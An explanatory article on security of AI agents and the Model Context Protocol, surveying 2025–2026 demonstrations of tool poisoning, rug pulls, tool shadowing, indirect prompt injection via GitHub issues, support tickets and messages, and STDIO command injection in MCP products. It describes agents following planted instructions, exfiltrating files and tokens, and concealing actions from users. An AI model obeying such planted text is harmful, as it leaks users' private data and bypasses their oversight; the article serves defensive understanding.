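# Security guidance for AI agents and the debate over the Model Context Protocol

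## AI agents, their tools and the Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, step by step. A tool is any function that other software runs when the model calls it, such as a web search, a database query, or a command that edits a file or sends an email. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to such tools and to outside data. The US National Security Agency calls it the de facto standard for making these connections in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

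AI agents pose a security problem because a model that reads text from strangers and can act with its user's permissions may follow the strangers' instructions. In 2025 researchers showed that a tool's description alone could cause this, an attack they named tool poisoning. Developers, companies and government agencies have argued ever since about whether responsibility for preventing such attacks lies with the people who maintain the protocol, the people who build on it, or the companies that train the models.

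Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Its rival OpenAI added support for it in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). In April, Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* reported that Google, another rival, planned to support it too. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block as a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

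### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or look up a flight on its own, but it can produce a request for another program to act on. That program is the host, the application the user runs, such as a coding assistant or a desktop chat program. The host also controls the text the model takes in at each step, called the model's context.

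The host turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. It first fills the context with the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is structured text giving a tool's name and the values to run it with. If the model produces a tool call, the host runs the tool, or passes the call to the program that does, and adds the result to the context as text. The model then runs again on the longer context. The loop stops when the model produces an answer with no tool call. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes essentially this loop and treats it as common to all AI agents.

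The NSA gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to plan an international trip. This prompt of a few words sets off a series of tool calls. The agent finds the user's location and the local time, then the nearest international airport, then visa requirements and flights, and finally puts together an itinerary. By the last step, most of the context has come from outside the user's prompt, and the model's next action depends on all of it.

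Coding agents run the same loop with more powerful tools. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, changes software directly on the user's machine. A bad tool call in a trip planner might book the wrong flight, while one in a coding agent might delete a project or upload a password file.

### Hosts, clients and servers

None of this requires MCP. Developers were connecting models to tools before it existed, but they had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents the standard as a solution to this problem. Ten applications and a hundred services could need up to a thousand connectors. If they share a protocol, each application and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 110.

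On the far side of the connection from the host is the MCP server, a program that offers tools. Inside the host sits an MCP client, the component that speaks the protocol to one server, and the host creates a new client for every server it connects to. The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. When the editor connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, it creates one client. When it then connects to a second server that gives access to local files, it creates another. (Many writers say "client" when they mean the whole host, which causes some confusion in the debate.)

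Many MCP servers are programs on the user's own computer, so the word "server" is a little misleading if it suggests a machine in a data center. The host starts a local server as a separate process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and standard output, the plain text channels that every command-line program has. This method is called the STDIO transport. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted on launch day, in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, that the first working version of MCP ran this way inside the Claude Desktop app. Installing a local server therefore means running somebody else's code on one's own machine. That code can usually do whatever the user can do, unless a sandbox limits which files and network addresses it can reach.

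A remote server runs on its provider's machines, and hosts reach it over HTTP, the protocol of the web. It typically serves many hosts at once. The risk is more to the service and its accounts than to the user's laptop. The security company PortSwigger points out in *MCP server vulnerabilities* that an MCP server, like any other web API, accepts requests from any program that can send them, whether or not it is an AI assistant. A remote server that guards private data has to check who is calling, and MCP's maintainers have revised its authorization rules several times.

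### One exchange from start to finish

The official overview's step-by-step example of a request to a weather service shows where text enters the model's context and who wrote it.

The host's client first contacts the server. Until 2026, it did this through an opening handshake that set up a session. The protocol version of July 28, 2026 removed both the handshake and the session, so each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). A client can send an optional discovery request to find out beforehand what a server supports.

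Next the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for each of its tools. The entry for the weather tool contains a name, `weather_current`, and a description in ordinary language of what the tool does and when to use it. It also contains an input schema, which formally specifies the values the tool accepts, in this case a required location and an optional choice of units. Software can check a call against the schema and reject one that lacks a location. It can't check the description in a comparable way, because the description is free text and whoever wrote the server can put anything in it.

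The host merges the entries from all its servers into one list and makes it available to the model. Under the architecture guide of the Model Context Protocol, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This principle restricts only what the servers receive. The model's context can still contain descriptions from different servers alongside the user's request, and a sentence in one description can refer to a tool from another server.

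When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model produces a call that names `weather_current` and gives "San Francisco" as the location and "imperial" as the units. The host intercepts the call, identifies the server that offers that tool and sends it a `tools/call` request. The server runs its own code and returns a result, in this case text. The host adds that text to the conversation, and the model produces either a reply to the user or another call.

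The tools specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends that a person should always be able to deny a model's tool call before the server acts on it. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation. These are recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("must"), and the specification leaves the design of the interface to whoever builds the host.

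A server may also add, remove or alter tools at any time. A client can subscribe to notices of these changes and fetch the new list, which replaces the old one in the host's registry. Developers need this because services change, but it also means that a tool may change after a user has approved it.

### Why planted text can steer an agent

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. The injection is "indirect" when the text arrives through content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's result, so the attacker doesn't need to interact with the model directly.

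Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, gives a simple example in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025). A user connects an agent to a personal WhatsApp account through a server with tools for listing and sending messages. Somebody then sends the user a WhatsApp message containing an order to forward the user's chats to another number. When the agent fetches new messages, the order enters the model's context, and some models may act on it. This can happen even if the server works exactly as its developer intended. The user may not notice, depending on how the host displays the tool call.

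The name deliberately echoes SQL injection, an old attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and a carelessly written program pastes the command into its query. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the query and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats anything in the surname field as a command.

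Language models have no such separate channel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the small unit of text that models process. The model continues the text so far, which includes the developer's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's message. The NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as programmers can stop SQL injection.

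Developers try to separate instructions from data in other ways. Hosts can put markers around outside content to label it as data, and companies can train models to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user. Both can help, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* classes these measures, along with filters that look for injection attempts, as efforts to impose the idea of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not inherently distinguish them. A marker is more text, and training gives a model a strong tendency to respect it but no guarantee that it will. By contrast, a database that receives a surname separately from the query has no way to run it as a command.

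### The confused deputy and least privilege

The NCSC suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the systems programmer Norm Hardy told a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. A user once named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

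Hardy finds it hard to say who was to blame. The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong only later, when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. The problem, in Hardy's account, was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority.

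The parallel with agents is close. The WhatsApp agent has its user's authority to read and send messages, and it uses that authority to follow instructions in text supplied by a stranger. Its developer may also have made no mistake, and the problem may have arisen only when someone connected another tool.

Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to agents. Hardy wanted the user to hand the compiler a "capability", an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user without a token for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it. This works because the compiler's code can use one token for the statistics and another for the output. In an ordinary agent, the model produces each action from everything in its context, so text from different sources is mixed before the host receives the call. The host gets no reliable record of whose text prompted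 it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, includes least privilege among its design principles. Under this principle, a program should have only the access its task needs. This limits the damage a confused agent can do, but does not prevent the confusion. For example, an agent that summarizes email needs to read messages but not send them. A planted message might still confuse the agent and spoil the summary, but the agent could not mail the inbox to an attacker if it had no tool for sending anything out.

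It is hard to know in advance what a task will need. A compiler does much the same job every day, but people want agents largely because they can work out the steps as they go. A trip planner that starts with flight listings may turn out to need a calendar, a passport number and a payment card. If the user grants all of that at the start, the agent has far more access than most requests call for, but granting it piece by piece means the user has to keep approving new requests for access.

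Many developers learn principles like these through checklists. Some of the best known come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security. Its Top Ten list of web application risks has been a standard reference since the early 2000s, and it now publishes similar lists for language models and agents.

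## What researchers showed in 2025: poisoned tools and over-broad permissions

*MCP Security Notification*, published by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs on April 1, 2025, made tool poisoning public. The company's researchers had built a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to a popular coding agent. When the user asked for a sum, the agent also handed over private files.

Invariant used its posts to advertise software it sold for protecting agents, which is a reason to read its recommendations with some care. But the experiments take only a few lines of code, and other researchers soon got similar results. People on all sides of the later dispute accept that the attacks work.

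### Two experiments with Cursor

In both experiments the host was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

The addition tool takes two numbers and a piece of text called "sidenote", which addition doesn't need. The tool's code is harmless and returns the correct sum. Invariant put the whole attack in the tool's description. Below an ordinary line about adding two numbers, the researchers inserted a block marked as important. In it, they claimed that the tool would not work unless the model first read two files on the user's machine and passed their contents as the sidenote. One was Cursor's configuration file, which lists the user's MCP servers and often holds the passwords or keys for them. The other was an SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. They also asked the model not to mention the files, saying this might upset the user, and to explain the mathematics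 of addition at length instead.

When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed these instructions. It read the files into the model's context, then called the addition tool with the two numbers and the files' contents. Cursor sent this call to the malicious server as it would any other, so the attacker's code received the data without having to break into anything.

The user saw very little of this. Beurer-Kellner (2025), one of the two researchers, wrote in a separate account that Cursor showed the user that the tool existed but not its description. Cursor did ask for confirmation before the call, as the MCP specification recommends, but the dialog showed only a simplified tool name and hid most of the input. Even the expanded view left out the SSH key, so the user appeared to be approving only the addition of two numbers.

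This first experiment is weak as a threat because Beurer-Kellner's malicious server ran on the user's own machine, where ordinary code in the server could usually steal the SSH key without involving the model. A poisoned description is more useful to the attacker when the server is remote or runs in a sandbox, because the server's code then can't reach the user's files but the agent still can. The programs that developers use to search code for dangerous behavior also don't normally check descriptions, because they are plain text, as Li and Gao (2025) point out in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*.

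In a second experiment, which did not rely on the user's files, Invariant's researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with another bogus addition tool. They filled the addition tool's description with instructions about the email tool. As long as the addition tool was present, they wrote, every email had to go to a certain address for technical reasons, with the real recipient given in the body. They added that the application would otherwise crash and lose data, and that the user did not need to hear about such details. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the email to the attacker.

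The user saw the agent use a trusted tool to send an email, as requested. The attacker's address appeared only in the input to that tool call, and the agent did not mention the change. The agent had not called the addition tool, and the email server had correctly carried out a valid request. The two servers' descriptions appeared together only in the model's context.

Other researchers confirmed the main point within weeks. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a version in which the planted instructions take effect only when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then sends the attacker the whole conversation up to that point. *MCP*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, gives an example from Claude Desktop. The researcher wrote a description for a message-of-the-day tool that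 asked the model to tell a pirate joke and then not call the tool. The model told the joke and did not call the tool. Connecting a server therefore gives its author some influence over the model, even if the agent never uses the server's tools. The researcher got a similar result in ChatGPT with a kind of connector that does not use MCP.

Li and Gao, at the University of Delaware, tested poisoned tool descriptions on Claude Desktop and the coding agents Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, with up to three models on each. Both of Invariant's attacks worked on all four hosts. Li and Gao ran each combination only five times, too few to measure how often an attack succeeds, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the planted instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning, but it followed them anyway. Claude Desktop sometimes showed a message refusing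 the request and then made the tool call.

### Tool poisoning, rug pulls and tool shadowing

Invariant's three terms overlap, and it helps to keep them apart before going further.

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a study of where defenses for the protocol belong, uses essentially the same definition. Whoever controls the server controls this text, which may already contain the injection when the user installs the server. Only some attacks require the agent to call the poisoned tool. The first Cursor experiment did, because the stolen files left through that tool's input.

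In a rug pull, a server's operator offers a harmless tool, waits for the user to approve it, and then changes its description or behavior. The new description can do anything that a poisoned one can.

In tool shadowing, a tool description on one server changes how the agent uses another server's tool, as in the email experiment. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool, so the tool may not appear in the log the user sees.

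A week after the first post, the researchers combined all three. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a malicious server with a tool that returned a fact of the day. The second time the server started, it replaced the tool's description with instructions about a trusted server's tool for sending WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number. Cursor showed a confirmation dialog, but the user saw only an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting because a long run of spaces had pushed the stolen chats off the right side and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

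Some later writers use "tool shadowing" to mean something else. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, applies it to a malicious tool whose name or description makes the model choose it over a legitimate one. Li and Gao found a related bug in Cursor. If two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, even when the model had correctly picked the other.

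Beurer-Kellner used the rug pull to answer people who said they would never install an obviously malicious tool. An attacker could publish a useful tool, let it gain users for some weeks and then add the planted instructions in an update. Invariant compared this to a familiar problem with PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where an attacker can upload a package and add harmful code later.

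Cursor had a flaw of this kind in its own settings. Developers working on the same project may share a configuration file that contains the command for starting each MCP server. Cursor asked a user to approve an entry but did not ask again if somebody changed the command. Check Point's *CVE-2025-54136*, named after the flaw's number in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, explains that an attacker with access to the shared project could get a harmless command approved and then replace it with a malicious one. Cursor would then run the malicious command every time the victim opened the project. The attack doesn't involve the model. Cursor released a fix on July 29, 2025, which asks for approval again after any change, even an added space, according to Cyber Security News. The security company Tenable reports that attackers had not exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

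### Invariant's three proposed mitigations

Invariant proposed that hosts show users the full description of every tool and make clear which parts the model reads. It also wanted hosts to "pin" each server and its tools to a fixed version. When the user approves a tool, the host can compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of its description, then compare that with a new hash before each use. Finally, Invariant called for stricter boundaries between servers, with controls on what data can pass from one to another.

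Pinning works well against changed descriptions. Willison, who was otherwise pessimistic about prompt injection, agreed that hosts could prevent such rug pulls if they showed users the descriptions and alerted them to any change. Cursor's fix for its configuration flaw follows the same principle. But pinning doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. A remote server's operator can also change the code behind a tool without changing its description.

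Showing users the tool descriptions helps only if they can see and judge what is in them. Embrace The Red demonstrated that a description could contain instructions in special Unicode characters that Claude Desktop did not display but the model could interpret. Li and Gao also got around this defense by leaving the description alone and making the tool fail on purpose. The tool returned an error message claiming that a required input was missing, and the models frequently fetched it. This worked more often than poisoning the description, and the hosts did not show the error message to the user.

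The boundaries between servers are probably the hardest of the three to build. Invariant Labs noted that a sandbox around the malicious server would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, which relied only on the model following instructions. A host would have to restrict the tool calls themselves, for example by refusing to message a number the user never supplied. Such a rule needs a reliable record of what the user asked for, separate from the rest of the model's context.

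### A public issue and private repositories

In all the attacks on models described so far, the attacker controls a server that the user has connected. On April 9, Invariant updated its WhatsApp post with an experiment that needed no malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message with planted instructions, much like the one in Willison's example, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after listing recent chats. They found this attack slightly harder, because their earlier text failed until they disguised it as the end of a record in the list of chats. They thought this might be because training leads models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

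The next case involved GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and files and propose changes to the code. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server works through the user's account, so the agent can also access their private repositories.

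Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) describes a user with one public repository, for a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The attacker files an issue about the game. In the part Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the attacker praises the project, regrets that its author is not better known, and suggests reading the README in each of the author's repositories and adding a chapter about the author.

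The user then asked Claude Desktop, running the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent fetched the issues and followed the suggestion. It read from the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, on the public repository. Anyone on the internet could now read the names of the user's private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. (Invariant had set up the account and its contents for the purpose.)

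By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent when it tried to access the private repositories. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* makes this point too. But Invariant observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even a user who watches may miss the attack, because coding agents routinely read files and open pull requests. The planted text is also hard to recognize as an attack because it contains no obviously forbidden request, and an author who wanted more publicity might well have asked an agent for the same thing.

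Invariant stressed that GitHub's server had no bug and that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. The agent was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, a program tricked into misusing its own authority.

One commenter in the forum discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* saw little new in the attack. The commenter argued that people who give a model a credential should assume it may do anything the credential allows, and that GitHub already offered access tokens covering only one repository. With a token for the game alone, the agent could not have read the private projects. Invariant also recommended least privilege, but it considered token permissions too rigid for many agents. It suggested a rule that a host could enforce while the agent works, limiting the agent to one repository per session. Either measure would have prevented this leak, but both would hinder a developer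 who wants help with several repositories at once, which is a common reason for granting broad access.

In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs to tool calls on public repositories and blocking those that contained exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that its server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. Probably neither change would have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because the planted text was visible and a salary does not resemble a password or access key. GitHub also introduced an optional "lockdown mode", which hides public content written by anyone without permission to change the repository's code. This would have kept the stranger's issue out of the agent's context, but it would also hide legitimate bug reports from strangers. According to GitHub's documentation,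 developers may want to turn the mode off for tasks such as sorting incoming issues, which is quite similar to what the user in Invariant's demonstration had asked for.

### A support ticket and a whole database

In July 2025, General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, published an attack on users of Supabase, which provides databases for apps and websites. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarizes the attack. A small company keeps its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, along with private data that includes a table of integration tokens, the credentials the company's software uses to log in to other services. A developer there uses Cursor with Supabase's MCP server and asks the agent to list the latest tickets.

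Supabase databases can use row-level security, which limits the rows of a table each user may read or change. These rules should prevent a customer who files a ticket from reading the tokens. But the agent connects through `service_role`, a special role that is exempt from the rules. The attacker files a ticket asking the agent to read the table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the agent complies, the attacker can open the ticket and read the tokens.

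This setup is easier to exploit than the email and WhatsApp attacks that relied on a second server, because a single server supplies the planted text, the private data and a way to send that data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". He gave Supabase some credit because its documentation already recommended a read-only mode, in which the agent can't write to the database and so can't post the tokens in the ticket. He still considered read-only access risky and wanted the company to warn users about prompt injection much more explicitly.

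Supabase replied formally on September 16 in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). It accepted that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks leaking data, but it denied that the problem was specific to MCP and said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also objected to the claim that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, since the rules remain in force. That is correct but does not help much, because Supabase concedes that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges, and rules that exempt the agent's role do not protect the tokens from the agent.

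Supabase was more candid about its own defenses. It had wrapped database query results in warnings telling the model not to follow any commands in the results, and had tested these warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool. It had also experimented with using models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and the company concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of real customers, and to use test databases or anonymized copies instead.

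That advice would prevent the leak, but Supabase had already explained why many of its users would not follow it. The person who wrote Supabase's reply had at first wanted to dispute General Analysis's server setup, which no security team would have approved. But many people who now build software with AI work alone, have no security team and develop directly on their production database, so the setup in the demonstration is fairly normal for them.

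Researchers found the same pattern in other products. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack by the security company Zenity Labs that starts with an email to a customer support address. The targeted company's software automatically turns the email into a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, and a developer's Cursor agent later reads the ticket. The planted text says there is a "rotten apple" somewhere in the code and asks the agent to look it up on a website that the attacker controls. The description of the apple fits a common type of access token but never mentions passwords or keys, so a model trained to protect secrets might not identify the token as one.

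The route by which data leaks can be just as hard to spot. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* concerns a server that Anthropic wrote for the workplace chat program Slack and no longer maintains. An agent using it can leak data to outsiders even if it can post only in a private channel, because Slack automatically visits any link in a message to prepare a preview. If the agent posts a link with private data in the address, that visit sends the data to whoever runs the website.

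### Demonstrations and real harm

The attacks in the table below were all demonstrations. Researchers wrote the planted text themselves and did not steal from real victims. Poisoned descriptions also seem to have been rare among public servers at first. Li and Gao collected servers from public registries in the summer of 2025 and found 18 with suspicious descriptions. Developers had published most of these servers as examples or for teaching. Researchers later found malicious MCP packages in real use.

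The lack of reported victims is only weak evidence that nobody was using these methods. In the GitHub and Supabase cases, the agent acts through the user's own account with tools the user has approved, so its logged actions may look like ordinary work. A victim could easily miss the leak or fail to connect it with an agent.

| Case | Source of the planted text | Authority the agent held | Route out for the data | Demonstration or real harm |
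|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs, addition tool in Cursor | Tool description on a malicious server | Reading files on the user's machine | Input to the malicious tool | Demonstration |
| Invariant Labs, redirected email in Cursor | Tool description on a malicious server | Sending email through a trusted server | Email to the attacker's address | Demonstration |
| Invariant Labs, WhatsApp with a malicious server | Tool description changed after approval | Reading and sending WhatsApp messages | WhatsApp message to the attacker | Demonstration |
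| Invariant Labs, WhatsApp without one | Message from a stranger | Reading and sending WhatsApp messages | WhatsApp message to the attacker | Demonstration |
| Invariant Labs, GitHub | Issue on a public repository | Reading private repositories, writing to a public one | Public pull request | Demonstration |
| General Analysis, Supabase | Customer's support ticket | Full access to the database | New message in the same ticket | Demonstration; no customer had reported a leak by September 2025 |
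| Zenity Labs, Jira and Cursor | Support email turned into a ticket | Reading the project's code, visiting websites | Request to the attacker's website | Demonstration |

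## The case that the protocol is unsafe by design

Some people who studied these attacks concluded that MCP itself was unsafe. In its first post on tool poisoning, Invariant Labs wrote that MCP placed too much trust in tool descriptions. It called this "a fundamental flaw" and wanted changes to the protocol as well as to servers and hosts. The same month, Elena Cross complained more bluntly in *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security* that MCP made integration easy but had no authentication standard and no way to check whether anyone had tampered with a tool. (The post also promotes ScanMCP.com, a scanner for MCP tools.) A year later, in April 2026, OX Security took the argument furthest in a report on how MCP starts local servers.

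Critics argue, roughly, that a model treats a tool's description as an instruction, yet MCP passes descriptions from whoever runs a server to the model without any guarantee that they are trustworthy, and lets the server change them after the user has approved the tool. The protocol also doesn't require servers to check who is calling them. Most developers use the official code without adding the protections it lacks, so a weakness in the standard appears in many products at once. The critics conclude that the maintainers should fix the standard, since one change could remove the weakness from all those products. They are appealing to "secure by design", the principle that whoever makes a product should ship it safe rather than leave users to secure it.

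### Descriptions, authorization and defaults

The experiments of 2025 leave little doubt that models often follow instructions they find in tool descriptions. That weakness lies in the models, and Embrace The Red's test in ChatGPT didn't involve MCP. But MCP exposes models to many descriptions written by strangers. A developer who writes a connector by hand usually writes its description too, while an MCP user may take descriptions from a dozen servers.

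Invariant also claimed that MCP's security model assumes these descriptions are trustworthy. The later specification of November 2025, which Kanellopoulos quotes in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, says instead that developers should consider a description untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. It uses a stricter "must" for annotations, the optional labels with which a server describes a tool's behavior. A host can't do much with this advice, because the model needs the description to use the tool and the rule doesn't explain how to identify a trusted server. The specification acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

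The protocol also allows tool descriptions to differ between users. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's list of tools may no longer vary from one connection to the next, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) rules for tools still allow it to vary with the caller's credentials. This lets a server offer each caller only the tools that caller may use, which is sensible, but it also means that a reviewer who inspects a server may not see the descriptions another user gets.

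The complaint about authentication has held up less well. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) defines a standard way for a host to prove that it may use a remote server. Supporting it is optional, and WorkOS (2026) notes that this did not change in the July 2026 revision. Local servers are supposed to take their credentials from settings on the user's machine. An optional check is a weakness for a remote server that holds private data, and the NSA also objects that the protocol leaves it to developers to tie a session to an identity. This weakness has little to do with tool poisoning, though, because a malicious server can require a login like any other, and in Invariant's GitHub demonstration the agent was using its owner's account with the owner's permission.

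Cross cites the security company Equixly, which found unsafe use of the command line in 43% of the MCP servers it tested. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* gives an example. A tool copies a code repository from an address that the model supplies, and its code inserts that address directly into a command. If the address ends with a semicolon and a second command, the computer runs the second command too. Programmers made this mistake for decades before MCP existed, and the protocol doesn't require it. The 43% figure suggests that many people who write MCP servers are careless, which is a reason to give them safer defaults, but it doesn't show that the protocol caused their mistakes.

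Stanley makes the link to the standard more carefully in *MCP security isn't inevitable*, arguing that ecosystems "replicate whatever is easiest", so the safe way should be the easiest. By that reasoning, a critic who blames MCP needs an example of something dangerous that the official code makes easy and that many developers copied, which OX believed it had found.

### How a setting becomes a command

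A host starts a local server by following a configuration entry that a user or developer wrote. The entry has two main parts, a command (the name of a program) and its arguments. A typical entry has the command `python` and the argument `myapp.py`, which runs a server written in Python.

Developers seldom write the code that acts on this entry. They use MCP's official software development kit, or SDK, a library of ready-made code that exists for Python, TypeScript, Java and several other languages. The security company Cantina read the Python and TypeScript versions and found that both pass the command and arguments on to the operating system, which starts the program. Neither version checks beforehand that the program is an MCP server. (It would be hard to check, because the obvious way to find out is to start the program and see whether it answers.)

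So the entry can name any program. OX Security gives the example of `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, with arguments that make it delete everything on the disk. The SDK starts `rm`, gets no proper reply and returns an error, but by then the command has run.

This is harmless if the person who writes the entry owns the machine, since they could have typed the same command themselves. According to Cantina, an attack needs software that starts programs from such entries, a way for untrusted input to reach the entries, and enough privileges for the new program to do damage. MCP's maintainers don't deny any of this. Cantina quotes the notes of their meeting on March 31, 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." The dispute is over who should keep untrusted input from reaching the entry.

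### OX Security's disclosure

OX first found the problem in GPT Researcher, a program that let users set up their own local MCP server through a web page. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that any command a user entered there ran on the machine hosting the program. OX's researchers at first blamed LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, whose code GPT Researcher used. They then traced the behavior to the official SDK and looked for other products that had inherited it.

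OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* groups the results into four routes of attack. The simplest needs only a settings page that strangers can reach. LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building AI workflows, gives a session token to anyone who asks. An attacker can use that token to add a "server" whose command takes over the machine. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow open to the internet.

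Flowise, a similar product, already guarded against this danger by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters from the input. One of the allowed commands was `npx`, which developers use to fetch and run JavaScript packages. Its `-c` option runs whatever command follows it, so OX put the forbidden command there and bypassed the restrictions in a single step.

A third route goes through the model. Windsurf let its agent edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. In OX's demonstration, the victim copies a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website, and the site then serves the agent a different text with planted instructions. The agent adds a new server to the file, and Windsurf immediately runs that server's command. OX calls this "zero-click". That is slightly overstated, since the victim has to copy the prompt, but Windsurf never asked for approval. Other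 coding assistants asked for approval at least once, although the user might not see what they were approving.

OX Security's announcement identifies the fourth route as public registries of MCP servers, and nine of those registries accepted a harmless test entry. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* instead describes products that had hidden the local-server option without removing it. Letta, a platform for building agents, for example, offered only remote servers on its website. OX's researchers logged in, intercepted their own browser's request, changed the connection type to STDIO and added a command, which then ran on Letta's production servers.

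Letta was one of six live services on which OX managed to run commands. The announcement also listed ten flaws with CVE numbers:

| CVE | Product | How the attacker's command gets in | Status in OX's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65720 | GPT Researcher | Settings page, no login needed | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30617 | Langchain-Chatchat | Settings page, no login needed | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30618 | Fay | Settings page, no login needed | Reported |
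| CVE-2026-30624 | Agent Zero | Settings page, no login needed | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30616 | Jaaz | Network request, no login needed | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30623 | LiteLLM | Settings, by a logged-in user | Patched |
| CVE-2026-33224 | Bisheng | Settings, by a logged-in user; anyone can register | Patched |
| CVE-2026-30625 | Upsonic | Options of an allowed command | Warning added |
| CVE-2026-30615 | Windsurf | Planted instructions that make the agent edit its settings | Reported |
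| CVE-2026-26015 | DocsGPT | Altered request to a hidden setting | Patched |

All ten flaws are in products built on MCP, and none are in the protocol or its SDK. OX can fairly reply that finding the same flaw in so many products supports its case against the design. It lists five more of the same kind that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, including the Cursor bug that let an attacker replace an approved command. When that many teams make the same mistake with the same code, the code probably makes that mistake easy. But nobody has counted the teams that used the SDK safely, so we can't tell from the list how common the mistake is.

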